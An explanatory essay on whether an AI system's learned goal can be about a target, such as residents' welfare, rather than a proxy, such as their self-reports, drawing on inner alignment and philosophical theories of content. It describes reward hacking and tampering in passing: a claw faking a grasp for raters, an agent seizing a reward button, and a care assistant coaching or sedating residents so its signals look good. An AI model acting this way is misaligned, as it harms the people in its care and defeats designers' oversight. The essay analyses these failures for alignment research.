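# Can an AI's learned goal be about a target it cannot tell apart from a proxy?

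## What it means for an AI's goal to have a hidden target

Developers often train an AI system to promote something they cannot measure directly. For example, they may want a chatbot to be helpful but record its ratings, or want patients to recover but record what patients write on a form. What the designers want promoted is the *target*, and a measurable sign that usually accompanies it is a *proxy*. The aim the system acquires in training is its *learned goal*. If everything inside the system responds only to the proxy, can the learned goal still be about the target? Philosophers have long asked how a thought comes to be about one thing rather than another. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have encountered the same question with reward signals and neural networks.

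### The care assistant

Imagine an AI assistant in a care home. It schedules visits, suggests walks and calls the staff when something looks wrong. Its designers want the residents to be well. No instrument measures that, so every evening the software asks each resident whether they are well, and logs a 1 for yes and a 0 for no. A chain runs from the designers to the inside of the assistant:

- The designers intend the residents to be well, and so they set up the evening question.
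- A resident is well or is not. Call this W. It is the target.
- The resident reports being well or does not. Call this P, the proxy. W is the main cause of P but not the only one: some residents say they are fine out of politeness, and some complain on good days.
- The software copies the report into a log, without error. The log entry is the recorded reward.
- The entry reaches the assistant as input, and an internal state, S, switches on or off in response.

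W lies further from S along this chain than P does, so W is called the more *distal* cause of S and P the more *proximal*.

The assistant uses S to choose between plans. For each plan it considers, the network predicts whether the day would end in the kind of situation that turns S on, and the assistant picks the plan with the best prediction. So the assistant's goal is about whatever S is about.

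Suppose that residents are well half the time, that P matches W 90% of the time, and that S matches P 95% of the time. Each link fails equally often in either direction, and failures at one link are independent of failures at the other. Over 1,000 evenings, residents complain on 50 of the 500 when they are well and report being well on 50 of the 500 when they are unwell. S agrees with W when both links work (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855) or when both fail and the errors cancel (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005), so they agree on 86% of evenings.

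Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on a website that explains alignment problems, describes a well-known example of a similar chain. The designers want one apricot on a plate. A human observer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot, and the agent receives a video feed and the button's signal. While the agent can do little, only a real apricot triggers the signal. A more capable agent could fool the observer with an easily made fake, seize the button, or alter the connection between the button and its own input. The care assistant could similarly coach residents to say yes. *Tampering* means changing a measurement or a reward without changing what it was meant to measure.

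### Reward and learned goal

A *reward* is a number that a training process records after a system acts. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. For chatbots, the number often comes from people's judgements of the output, or from a second model that predicts those judgements. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system instead learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

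The training procedure does not write a goal into the system. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to the trash. That doesn't imply that the agent comes to value reward, and it leaves open what the agent ends up aiming at.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for this gap. It distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap holds water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything itself. A neural network, though, can run its own search over possible plans. The *base objective* is the criterion that training uses to select the network, and the *mesa-objective*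 is the criterion that the network uses in its own search ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta"). The paper also defines a *behavioural objective*, which is the objective that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover.

"Learned goal" is a broader term than "mesa-objective", since a system may have aims without running an explicit search. Ngo and colleagues use a suitably looser test, under which a system has internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether the behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, its operator asks what it was trying to do. Asking that doesn't require a precise definition of a goal, but measuring an agent's goals does, and mathematicians are still looking for one.

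Hubinger and colleagues divide alignment into two problems along the same line. *Outer alignment* concerns the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, which for the care assistant is the gap between W and P. *Inner alignment* concerns the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Because the care assistant's base objective is about reports, a learned goal that was really about welfare would count as an inner alignment failure, even though welfare is what the designers want.

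### What a goal is about

The *content* of an internal state is what the state is about. Its *referent* is the thing in the world it picks out. For most purposes the distinction does not matter, but content can differ even when the referent is the same. For example, the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but a person can understand both names without knowing that they refer to the same planet.

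Content matters because it settles what counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. Paper caused the mental state, yet the state is about cats, and that is why the person is wrong. This is *misrepresentation*, and many philosophers hold that a state which could never misrepresent would not represent anything. (The encyclopedia, following the philosopher Robert Cummins, calls the paper the "target" of the representation. That is a different use of the word from the one here, where the target is what designers want promoted.)

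The same test applies to S. On 50 evenings in 1,000, a resident who is unwell reports being well, and S usually comes on. S is then right if it is about reports but wrong if it is about welfare. Over all evenings, S misrepresents 5% of the time if it is about reports and 14% if it is about welfare, even though the network, the residents and the log are the same in both cases. Goals have a similar standard, since a desire is either satisfied or not. When a resident politely lies about being well, a goal about reports is satisfied but a goal about welfare is not.

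There is a rival use of "content" in reinforcement learning that makes part of this difference vanish. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward function as a piece of notation, and take its meaning to be an ordering of *policies*, that is, of rules for choosing actions. Two reward functions that order all policies alike mean the same thing. Now suppose the assistant can influence reports only by making residents better or worse off. If a policy makes a resident well with probability *w*, the resident reports being well with probability

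0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.8*w*.

This rises whenever *w* rises, so rewarding welfare and rewarding reports rank the policies in the same order. In Abel and Ho's sense, the two goals therefore have the same content. If the assistant can coach residents, the rankings differ. This notion of content is useful, but it concerns which behaviour a goal favours, and two goals can favour the same behaviour while differing in what would satisfy them on a given evening.

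Hubinger and colleagues write that a mesa-objective is "determined entirely by its internal workings". This is plausible as a claim about which computation the network runs when it ranks plans, but much less obvious as a claim about what that computation is about. *Externalism* is the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its history or the community it belongs to. An externalist could accept the claim about which computation the network runs and reject the claim about its content.

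### Two things people call a goal

One person might say the assistant's goal is "to get Mrs Hall out for a walk", and another might say it is "to maximise the welfare score". The online essay *Two Notions of a Goal* calls the first a target state and the second a success metric. This report calls them the *state pursued* and the *measure of success*, so that "target" has only one meaning. The state pursued is a possible state of the world that the system's actions aim to bring about. The measure of success is the quantity by which the system ranks such states. *Two Notions of a Goal* specifies that this means success from the system's own perspective, so the designers' measure counts only if the system has adopted it.

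The hidden-target problem mostly concerns the measure. Someone who watches the assistant arrange walks learns one state that it pursues, but doesn't yet know whether the walks rank highly as a source of welfare or of cheerful reports.

The reward signal teaches the measure, but a signal can train a representation without being what the representation is about. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that for natural agents, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity of basic value, which the mind tries to maximise. He compares this to depth perception, where light on the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance and not the retina. The comparison doesn't show that the care assistant's measure is about something other than its reward signal. He also notes that if the signal misleads systematically,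 as sweetness does for an agent whose basic value is healthy eating, learning need not arrive at the right estimates.

### Three grades of indistinguishability

To say that a system "cannot tell" the target from the proxy can mean at least three things.

A target and a proxy are **confounded in training** when they always coincide in the training data, though the system could tell them apart elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent has to choose between them, and it can see the difference. Experimenters have since built such cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco 2022) describes one in which a coin always sat in the same place during training. The care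 assistant would be another such case if its designers had trained it only with candid residents, so that P always matched W, and if it also read medical notes from which it could later spot a polite lie.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a related but looser condition, *goal-environment ambiguity*, which holds when two objectives have the same set of optimal policies under every training condition. With the original numbers, W and P differ on one evening in ten, so they are not confounded in the strict sense. But by the calculation above, the same policies are best for both as long as the assistant can affect reports only through welfare. Training can therefore fail to favor one goal over the other even when the data contain many cases where the target and the proxy differ.

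**Not represented.** The inputs carry a difference between target and proxy, but no internal state of the system reflects it. Say the assistant hears each resident's spoken answer. A polite "I'm fine" has a slight flatness that a good nurse would catch, and the network keeps the words and discards the tone. Formally, for any two situations *x* and *y*,

if P(*x*) = P(*y*), then S(*x*) = S(*y*), whatever W(*x*) and W(*y*) are.

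Because S has a 5% error rate, it sometimes differs between two situations with the same report. We can treat these errors as random and unrelated to W, and hold fixed whether an error occurs when comparing *x* with *y*. The condition is then Pr(S on | P, W) = Pr(S on | P), so S comes on with probability 0.95 after a "yes" and 0.05 after a "no", whether or not the resident was really well. The condition must hold for every internal state of the system. If S did not vary with the tone but some other state did, the network would still represent the difference, and the open question would be why its planning didn't use it.

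People can be in this position too. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser range data to a human operator. The shapes of nearby objects affect the data, but the operator cannot interpret the raw points and so learns nothing from them.

A target is **unobservable** when no input the system could receive would differ between target and proxy. If residents answered by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the system no longer had the notes, a resident who pressed "yes" out of politeness would send the same signal as a contented one. The equation above still holds, but now because the input contains no difference for any state to pick up, so a better network would not help.

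This is a stronger condition than being a *latent variable*, which a model infers from observations but never observes itself. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, which was latent for astronomers before 1846. Astronomers worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so their inputs did differ according to whether Neptune was there. What is observable also depends on the equipment. Johann Galle added an input when he pointed a telescope at the right patch of sky, and a microphone in the care home would also add one.

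People often apply an argument about one of these conditions to another, where it may not hold. For example, a sceptic might argue that S cannot be about welfare because nothing inside the assistant distinguishes welfare from reports. That premise is true when the difference is unobservable or not represented. The corresponding premise about shape and colour is false for the agent in the maze, which can see both, so if that agent's goal is about redness, something else must explain why.

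Remedies for confounding also transfer poorly to hidden targets. The obvious one is to train on situations where target and proxy diverge, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls distinguishing levels. This method assumes that developers can train in such situations once they have found them, and that a reliable reward favours the true goal there. It might work for the assistant that discards tone of voice, if someone can supply rewards that follow welfare where the reports do not. The designers cannot, because they have only the reports. For the assistant with the button, no reward could teach it to respond differently to identical inputs.

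### Three questions, and the candidate answers

Disputes about hidden targets also run together three questions that have different kinds of answer.

What makes S about welfare rather than reports, or the reverse, is a question in what philosophers of language call *metasemantics*. Technical work tends to take an answer for granted. Friedl and colleagues, for instance, assume that a question put to an AI unambiguously refers to one variable in a language that the developers and the AI share, and they acknowledge that dropping this assumption could make their problem hard even to define. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) treats the question as an engineering problem, because a system that learns values from labelled examples needs some way to find the labels' referents in its own model of the world. Soares gives the example of a system trained to produce diamond, with training data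 that count carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a model of physics built from protons, neutrons and electrons, it might fail to find any carbon atoms in that model, leaving its goal with nothing to refer to. Soares treats gaps in the examples as a separate danger. If no example shows a machine imitating happiness and labels it as low in value, the system might settle on human-shaped things that proclaim happiness, and build animatronic ones.

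There might be a fact about what a goal refers to even if no behavioural test or inspection of the network could reveal it. Concluding that two goals are the same because no test could separate them requires an extra premise, roughly that there are no facts beyond what tests reveal. Anyone who relies on that premise should defend it.

Proving that S is about welfare would not change the network's weights, so the assistant that discards tone of voice would still treat a polite lie as good news. Whether a goal about welfare would lead to different plans, for example when the assistant discovers that it can coach residents, depends on what else the system represents.

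There are several accounts of what fixes the referent. If a state is about whatever it varies with most closely, or about its nearest regular cause, then S seems to be about reports. Philosophers have debated such accounts for decades using the example of a frog that snaps at flies and at anything else small, dark and moving. *Teleosemantics* looks instead to what selection or training shaped a state to do. There is no agreement on how this applies to AI. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning directs a language model's representations towards human beliefs, while *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) seeks an alternative to functions that depend on a system's causal history. Theories of language offer other accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) explains that a speaker may use a name to refer through a description,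 through a chain of use that leads back to a first naming, or by relying on experts. A system's model of the world may also contain welfare as a latent variable, distinct from reports, to which a goal can attach. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) holds that goal-directedness is not an objective measure. If that extends to the choice between welfare and reports, the other accounts would have nothing to explain.

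## Why correlation and causation favour the proxy

One way to find out what S is about is to look at what activates it. *Causal theories* of content start from this idea, and in the simplest version, a state is about dogs if dogs cause it. On *informational theories*, a state is about whatever thing in the world it carries the most information about. Both rely on facts that an engineer could in principle measure without asking what anyone intended, so they look well suited to neural networks. When a target affects a system only through a proxy, almost all of these theories imply that the system's state is about the proxy, or about something even closer to the system.

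### The frog and the pellet

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Suppose a metal pellet flies past a frog, and the frog snaps at it and swallows it. Some activity in the frog's brain connected the sight of the pellet to the snap. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) lists things that this activity might have been about: a fly, an insect, food, something that would help the frog reproduce, or only a small dark flying thing or a spot on the frog's retina.

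Whether the frog made a mistake depends on what its state was about. The pellet wasn't a fly or food, and swallowing it didn't help the frog reproduce, so the frog was wrong if its state was about any of those. But the pellet was a small, dark, flying thing, and it cast a spot on the retina. If the state was about either of those, the frog was right but unlucky. Other cases would distinguish between the remaining candidates. For example, a fly with a fatal infection is still a fly, but eating it doesn't help the frog reproduce.

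The frog snaps at the pellet whichever reading is correct, so watching it doesn't settle the question. The same question arises for S when a resident tells a polite lie, and Petersen raises it for rewards too. He imagines a machine that is rewarded whenever its camera shows a huge pile of paperclips. The reward might direct the machine to make paperclips or only to obtain images of them, which it could do by taping a photograph in front of the camera.

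### The disjunction problem and the distality problem

On the simple causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. Suppose someone looks out of a window at night and takes a cow for a horse. The cow has caused the state that horses usually cause, so on this theory the state means "horse, or cow at night". The animal outside fits that description, so the person hasn't made a mistake. The theory turns every apparent error into a correct response in this way, which leaves no room for misrepresentation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous as the *disjunction problem*, because the state ends up with an "or" in its content.

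The problem also arises in machine learning. Some researchers have found that models' internal states become more alike in structure as the models get larger, and have suggested that the models are converging on a representation of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that such measurements only show how states vary with inputs, so they can't settle whether a state is about horses or about horses together with whatever the model confuses with them.

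A different problem concerns distance along the causal chain. A horse reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to the brain state. Why is the state about the horse instead of the image? Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, separate this *distality problem* from Fodor's. "Horse" and "horse, or cow at night" are logically related descriptions of the same moment, whereas the horse and the retinal image are distinct links in a chain, one causing the other.

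The disjunction problem is to explain why S would be about "well" and not "well, or unwell but polite". The distality problem is to explain why S would be about the resident's welfare and not the report or the log entry. The two alternatives to welfare are closely related in the care home, because residents report being well exactly when they are well and candid, or unwell and polite. Still, a proposal can solve one problem without solving the other. An old proposal counts only the causes that operate under normal conditions. People don't mistake cows for horses in good light, so if good light is normal, the proposal excludes cows from the content of the thought "horse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that it doesn't exclude the retinal image, because horses cause the thought through that image even in perfect daylight. Likewise, counting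 candour as normal excludes residents who are unwell but polite, but candid residents still affect S only through their reports.

Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, argue that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content only has to correlate positively with the belief. This seems right. S comes on more often when residents are well, so on this theory it could be about welfare and still be wrong on 14% of evenings. But S also correlates with reports and log entries, so the theory needs a way to choose among the three, and the natural choice is the strongest correlate.

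### How much information S carries

*Mutual information* measures how much, on average, learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the amount of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. When two variables are each on half the time, and disagree with probability *e* in either direction, their mutual information is

I = 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

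S disagrees with the report on 5% of evenings and with the resident's welfare on 14%. So

I(S; P) = 0.71 bits and I(S; W) = 0.42 bits.

On a theory that S is about whatever it correlates with most strongly, S is therefore about the proxy. Improving the network makes this problem worse. If S copied reports without error, it would carry 1 bit of information about reports and 0.53 bits about welfare, widening the gap between them from 0.30 bits to 0.47.

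Other numbers wouldn't reverse the order either. The reason is the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, which applies whenever welfare reaches S only through reports. We can split the information that S carries about reports and welfare together in two ways:

I(S; P, W) = I(S; P) + I(S; W | P)

I(S; P, W) = I(S; W) + I(S; P | W).

The term I(S; W | P) is the information S carries about welfare once we know the report. It is zero, because welfare makes no further difference to S. Hence

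I(S; P) = I(S; W) + I(S; P | W).

Mutual information is never negative, so I(S; P) is at least as large as I(S; W). In the care home, the last term is 0.30 bits, which is exactly the difference between the two.

The same argument applies to the links between the report and S. The log copies reports without error, so S also carries 0.71 bits about log entries, and the theory doesn't determine whether S represents the report or the log entry. If we also allow states inside the network as candidates, S will usually carry more information about a state that directly drives it than about either of these. Artiga and Sebastián object to several recent theories on these grounds in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. Their example is a brain area that responds to faces. Its activity probably depends more closely on earlier activity in the visual system than on faces, so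 these theories would imply that it represents another part of the brain.

Restricting the candidates for what S represents might help. In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2025) argues that cognitive neuroscience already contains an implicit theory of content, on which a state represents the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. The restriction to the environment excludes other brain states but not residents' reports. Heemskerk also uses functions to narrow the candidates to those that could explain some capacity of the system. If a function excluded the reports but not welfare, S would be about welfare. But that result would depend on the function, because S shares more mutual information with the reports than with welfare.

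Mutual information may be the wrong measure. Roche and Sober tested eight purely probabilistic theories and 240 combinations of them. They assumed that each cause raises the probability of its effects, and that once the nearer cause is fixed, the more distant one makes no difference. Under these assumptions, the theories on which the state is about whatever makes it most probable, or whatever it most strongly confirms, always select the nearer cause. So does the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 0.90 between S and reports and 0.72 between S and welfare.

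One of the eight theories, which holds that a state is about whatever is most probable when the state is on, can avoid the distality problem. Suppose 98% of residents are well, instead of half, and the links are as reliable as before. When S is on, the resident is well with probability 0.997 and has reported being well with probability 0.993, so S would be about welfare, but only because nearly everyone is well anyway. The theory also fails to solve the disjunction problem, since "well, or unwell but polite" is always more probable than "well" if polite lies ever turn S on.

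None of the combinations solves both problems. Roche and Sober found another theory that does, using an odd measure of confirmation that squares the probabilities, but it fails a slightly more demanding version of the disjunction problem. They conclude that the research programme is still open. However, these theories are unlikely to help with the care assistant, because the condition that defeats most of them also makes its target hidden.

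### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor had a different idea, which doesn't involve comparing strengths. Cows at night set off a person's horse state, but only because they look like horses, and horses set it off. If horses stopped causing the state, cows would stop too. The reverse isn't true: with better glasses, the person might stop responding to cows and go on responding to horses. Fodor took this one-way dependence to be what makes the state about horses. Roughly, a state is about Xs if three conditions hold:

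1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and Xs don't depend on it in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at any given moment, and doesn't just reflect which connection came first.

The last condition is meant to exclude cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate because food did so earlier, but that doesn't make salivation a thought about food.

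We can apply Fodor's test to the care assistant by breaking the connections one at a time. Suppose the assistant stops responding to reports. Welfare then stops affecting S too, because it affected S only through reports. Now suppose instead that residents become afraid of the staff and answer at random. Welfare no longer affects S, but reports still turn S on and off. The connection from welfare to S therefore depends on the connection from reports to S, and not the other way round, so by Fodor's test S is not about welfare.

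Asymmetric dependence also implies that S is not about reports. If log entries stopped affecting S, reports would stop affecting it too. But if a bug filled the log with random entries, reports would stop affecting S while log entries still affected it. The same reasoning implies that S is about the input that reaches the network rather than the log. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this difficulty with the example of a dog that causes a mental state through a single sensory image, where the theory implies that the state is about the image. Asymmetric dependence does worse here than mutual information, which left the report tied with the log.

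The theory also has trouble when two causes look identical to the system. People once used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that they couldn't tell apart. Anything that stopped jadeite from setting off their jade state would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa. Because the dependence runs both ways, the state is about neither mineral on this theory. The care home with the button raises the same problem, because S can't stop responding to polite residents while still responding to contented ones.

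Another objection is that some causes bypass the senses. An electrode could set off a horse state in someone's brain whether or not horses do, which violates the second condition. Researchers routinely do something similar to neural networks, switching on internal states by editing a network's activity directly. If such edits count as causes, S isn't about anything on this theory.

### Several routes to the target

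So far, welfare has been able to affect S in only one way. Many philosophers have thought that a state can be about something distant if the system has several independent ways of detecting that thing.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the point with a thermostat. A simple thermostat has so few links to the world that someone could connect it to something else without changing anything inside it. This becomes harder as we add sensors and ways of acting. Dennett wrote of a rich enough system, "If you change its environment, it will notice, in effect". He also doubts that there is always a precise fact about content. Petersen applies the idea to the frog. If the frog snaps only when an infrared sensor also fires, "dark moving spot" no longer explains the snap, and the candidate must be at least "dark, warm, moving spot". Adding smell, hearing and a memory for past mistakes would rule out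 more candidates, until "fly" became the most plausible one left.

Petersen proposes to do the same with goals. A machine rewarded for pictures of paperclips might want only pictures. If designers also reward it for the feel of wire passing through its intake and the sound of clips landing on a pile, it becomes more plausible that the machine wants paperclips. He calls agents of this kind *miktotelic*, from Greek words for "blended" and "goal". For human happiness, he suggests rewarding smiles, laughter, reports of happiness, contented sighs, the absence of coercion, certain brain scans and much else, with rules for how the signals trade off. A learner that tries to make sense of these conflicting demands may come to suspect that one phenomenon lies behind them, though Petersen stresses that this is only a possibility.

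A worked example shows what several signs can achieve. Suppose the care home records five of them: the evening report, appetite, sleep, facial expression at dinner, and how often the resident calls the nurse. Each sign matches the resident's welfare 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. S comes on when at least three of the five are good. The majority is right with probability

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.20 + 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.94.

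S now agrees with welfare on 94% of evenings, but with each sign on only 81%. It carries 0.68 bits of information about welfare and 0.31 bits about each sign. A theory based on the strongest correlation would therefore favour welfare over any single sign. The data-processing inequality allows this because information about welfare no longer reaches S through just one sign.

The calculation depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the assistant arranges for residents to receive a sedative every evening, so that they sleep through the night, stop calling the nurse, look calm at dinner, eat what is in front of them and say they are fine. All five signs are then good every evening. If half the residents are still unwell, the majority is right only 50% of the time, and S carries no information about welfare. If residents instead receive the sedative on only one evening in ten, accuracy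 falls to 90%, and adding more signs could not raise it above 95% if the sedative affected all of them. Errors that are independent while nobody interferes may also become correlated once an agent looks for ways to improve all the signs together, since the easiest plan is often to use a single cause that affects every sign.

Petersen acknowledges a related difficulty he calls the recipe problem. Nobody knows which simple rewards, in which mixture, would produce a goal about human happiness, and the designers of a superintelligent system might not get a second attempt. Evolution gave people a mixture of rewards, for eating, sex and caring for children. Enough people reproduce as a result, but people have also found ways to get the rewards without reproducing.

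### Is the content just the combination of signs?

Even if the signs stay independent, someone can object that S is about their combination. S comes on exactly when at least three of the five signs are good, so it carries a full bit about "at least three good signs", compared with 0.68 bits about welfare. Welfare affects S only through the five signs, just as it did through the report, so the data-processing inequality applies to the signs as a set.

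The philosopher Fred Dretske faced this objection in 1986. His example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, is a marine bacterium that lives where there is little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it point towards magnetic north, which leads it down to the oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet can lead it up to its death. This could be a mistake about where the oxygen-free water is or a correct response to the local magnetic field. Adding a light sensor wouldn't settle the question, because the bacterium's state could then be about "magnetic north or reduced light".

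Dretske's answer was that the creature must be able to learn. If it can keep learning new ways to detect oxygen-free water, with no limit fixed in advance, no finite list of signs covers everything that could turn its state on. The water is what the signs have in common. Similarly, an assistant that used five signs this year might learn to use a resident's way of walking next year, and S would no longer match "at least three of the five".

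Whether this works is still disputed. It seems to deny determinate content to perceptual states that animals have from birth, and Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement. Peter Schulte has proposed instead that the state must come from a *constancy mechanism*, such as the one that keeps an approaching person looking the same size while their image on the retina grows. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* argues that the core of this proposal is a narrower version of Dretske's, and that Schulte gives no reason for narrowing it.

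Dretske's answer runs into trouble with the care assistant because something has to determine which new signs the system takes up. If the logged report determines this, the assistant will learn signs that predict reports. For example, the slight flatness in a polite "I'm fine" usually comes with a "yes" in the log, so an assistant that learned to detect it would treat it as a favourable sign. The list of signs could grow forever without S getting any closer to welfare. Open-ended learning can lead to the target only if the system gets feedback that depends on the target by some route other than the proxy. If developers freeze the network's parameters after training, the assistant may also have little ability to acquire new signs.

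### How a system would correct its errors

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) accepts that learning matters, but focuses on where the learning is heading. He thinks theories such as Dretske's face a dilemma. If a state must match its content perfectly during learning, the theory can't allow for mistakes made while learning, which are common. If a looser match is enough, a bird's state may match "fly", "prey" and "small dark speck" to different degrees, and the theory doesn't determine which of these is the content.

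On Buckner's theory, a state is about whatever it would probably come to indicate better through error-correcting learning in the system's environment, if learning changes it at all. He has in mind systems that predict their own future inputs and adjust themselves when the predictions fail. For example, an animal sees a plastic decoy and its duck state activates. Past learning leads it to expect quacking and feathers, but it hears no quacking, so it gives quacking more weight the next time. After many such corrections, the state settles on a cluster of features that reliably occur together, namely those of ducks. Buckner holds that the state was about ducks all along, even when the decoy activated it.

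Buckner argues that the animal can notice its error just by comparing the features it expected with the ones it observed. On his view, this avoids an apparent circularity, because the animal does not need to know that the state is about ducks or where the corrections will end.

The theory treats frogs and people differently. Buckner quotes Fodor's remark that frogs will go on snapping at pellets forever, whereas a person who swats at something that only looks like a fly can find out and recover. If frogs can't correct themselves, their states don't have the richer kind of content that would make snapping at a pellet a mistake. Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty" at the zoo. He says her concept was already about cats, and that she had made a mistake, because she would predictably learn the difference.

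He also describes an experiment on ravens that separated the target, being seen, from its usual proxy, a rival's gaze. Ravens behave differently when a rival can see them hiding food. Sceptics had argued that they respond only to the direction of the rival's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to steal food by watching through a peephole as an experimenter hid it. Later, the ravens hid their own food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of other ravens. No rival was visible, so there was no gaze to follow, and the ravens had never hidden food near a peephole before. They still guarded their food as they did when a rival was watching. This is good evidence that their behaviour didn't depend on a fixed list of gaze cues. The further conclusion that their earlier states were already about being seen also requires Buckner's theory.

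Suppose first that the assistant predicts only log entries. When a resident politely says yes, the log shows a 1 and the prediction succeeds. No error ever pushes S towards welfare, so the theory implies that S is about reports. Now suppose that the assistant also predicts how much residents will eat and whether they will join in activities. If a resident politely says yes but then leaves dinner untouched, the prediction fails, and the assistant may learn to notice the flat tone that it used to ignore. If corrections like this would eventually bring S into line with welfare, the theory implies that S is already about welfare, despite its mistakes.

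So a target the system could learn to detect may be the referent before the system detects it. This is an advantage over theories based only on current correlations. But the theory can't explain reference to an unobservable target, because there is never an error to correct.

Even in the favourable case, corrections might converge on physical health or sociability instead of welfare. Training on logged reports could also push S in the opposite direction from prediction errors, so the theory needs a criterion for which kind of learning counts. The problem is worse when developers freeze the parameters after training, because the content of S then depends on how learning *would* change it, and different training procedures would change it in different ways.

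### Mistakes as bad predictions

A simpler view is that a state is mistaken just when it leads to bad predictions. Suppose a cow at night sets off an observer's horse state. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse when a light is turned on, the prediction will fail, so the state was mistaken. If the observer thinks the light is equally likely to show a horse or a cow, then "horse, or cow at night" describes the state accurately, and there was no mistake. On this view, once we know every prediction a state leads to, there is no further question about what it represents.

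Researchers can test this standard, and it avoids Buckner's appeal to corrections that may never happen. By this standard, S is mistaken about a polite resident if it leads the assistant to expect a good appetite, but not if it leads the assistant to expect only a 1 in the log.

But predictions have contents too, and the observer could be predicting a horse or a horse-shaped pattern of light. If a prediction is about whatever the system compares it with, then it is about the system's next input, which is even closer to the system than the report is. If the prediction is about the horse, we need a theory of content to explain why.

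The standard also rules out some mistakes that seem possible. For example, someone can be wrong about whether a friend who has died was happy, even if no evidence will ever turn up. Anyone who denies this is assuming that there are no facts beyond what tests could reveal.

Goals raise a separate difficulty, because a goal isn't a prediction. Suppose the assistant chooses a plan and correctly predicts that the resident will say yes but leave his dinner. We can't tell from those correct predictions whether the assistant got what it was aiming for.

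## Whether training history can fix a distant referent

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping of earlier hearts. Philosophers call functions that come from such a history *etiological*. A damaged heart that can no longer pump still has that function. Teleosemantics extends this idea to content. A state is about one thing rather than another because of what selection or learning shaped it to do, and it misrepresents when it fails to do that.

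This solves a puzzle that mutual information leaves open. S carries exactly as much information about reports as reports carry about S, yet nobody thinks the reports are about S. In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski (2023) explains that a map is about a city, and not the reverse, because someone adjusted the map to fit the city. On Demski's version of the theory, a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. Training optimises a neural network, so the training history might settle whether S is about welfare or reports.

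### Four accounts of the frog

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a sender produces a signal, a receiver acts on it, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to each other. As Mann and Pain (2022) explain in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, the receiver's function determines what the signal must correspond to. In a frog, the visual system is the sender and the system that snaps the tongue is the receiver. The function of snapping is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so only when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means roughly "frog food here" and is not about retinal images, since those never fed a frog.

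Critics reply that a fly would feed a frog only if it also carried no infection and no crow was waiting nearby, so Millikan's theory seems to include these conditions in the content too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers that the visual system couldn't have the function of matching such conditions, since nothing reaching the frog's eye carried information about them. This answer would not exclude welfare in the care home, because reports do carry information about it.

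For David Papineau, a desire is about the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief is about the condition under which acting on it would satisfy the desire. But one action has a long series of useful effects. A frog catches an insect, swallows it, absorbs nutrients and eventually reproduces. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, picks out one of these effects by asking which is specific to the part in question. The heart's specific function is to pump, since a heart that pumps is working properly even if the lungs fail to supply oxygen. He doubts that frogs have desires, but their prey-catching system has the specific function of catching insects, which it has performed even if the stomach then fails. So the frog's state is about a flying insect.

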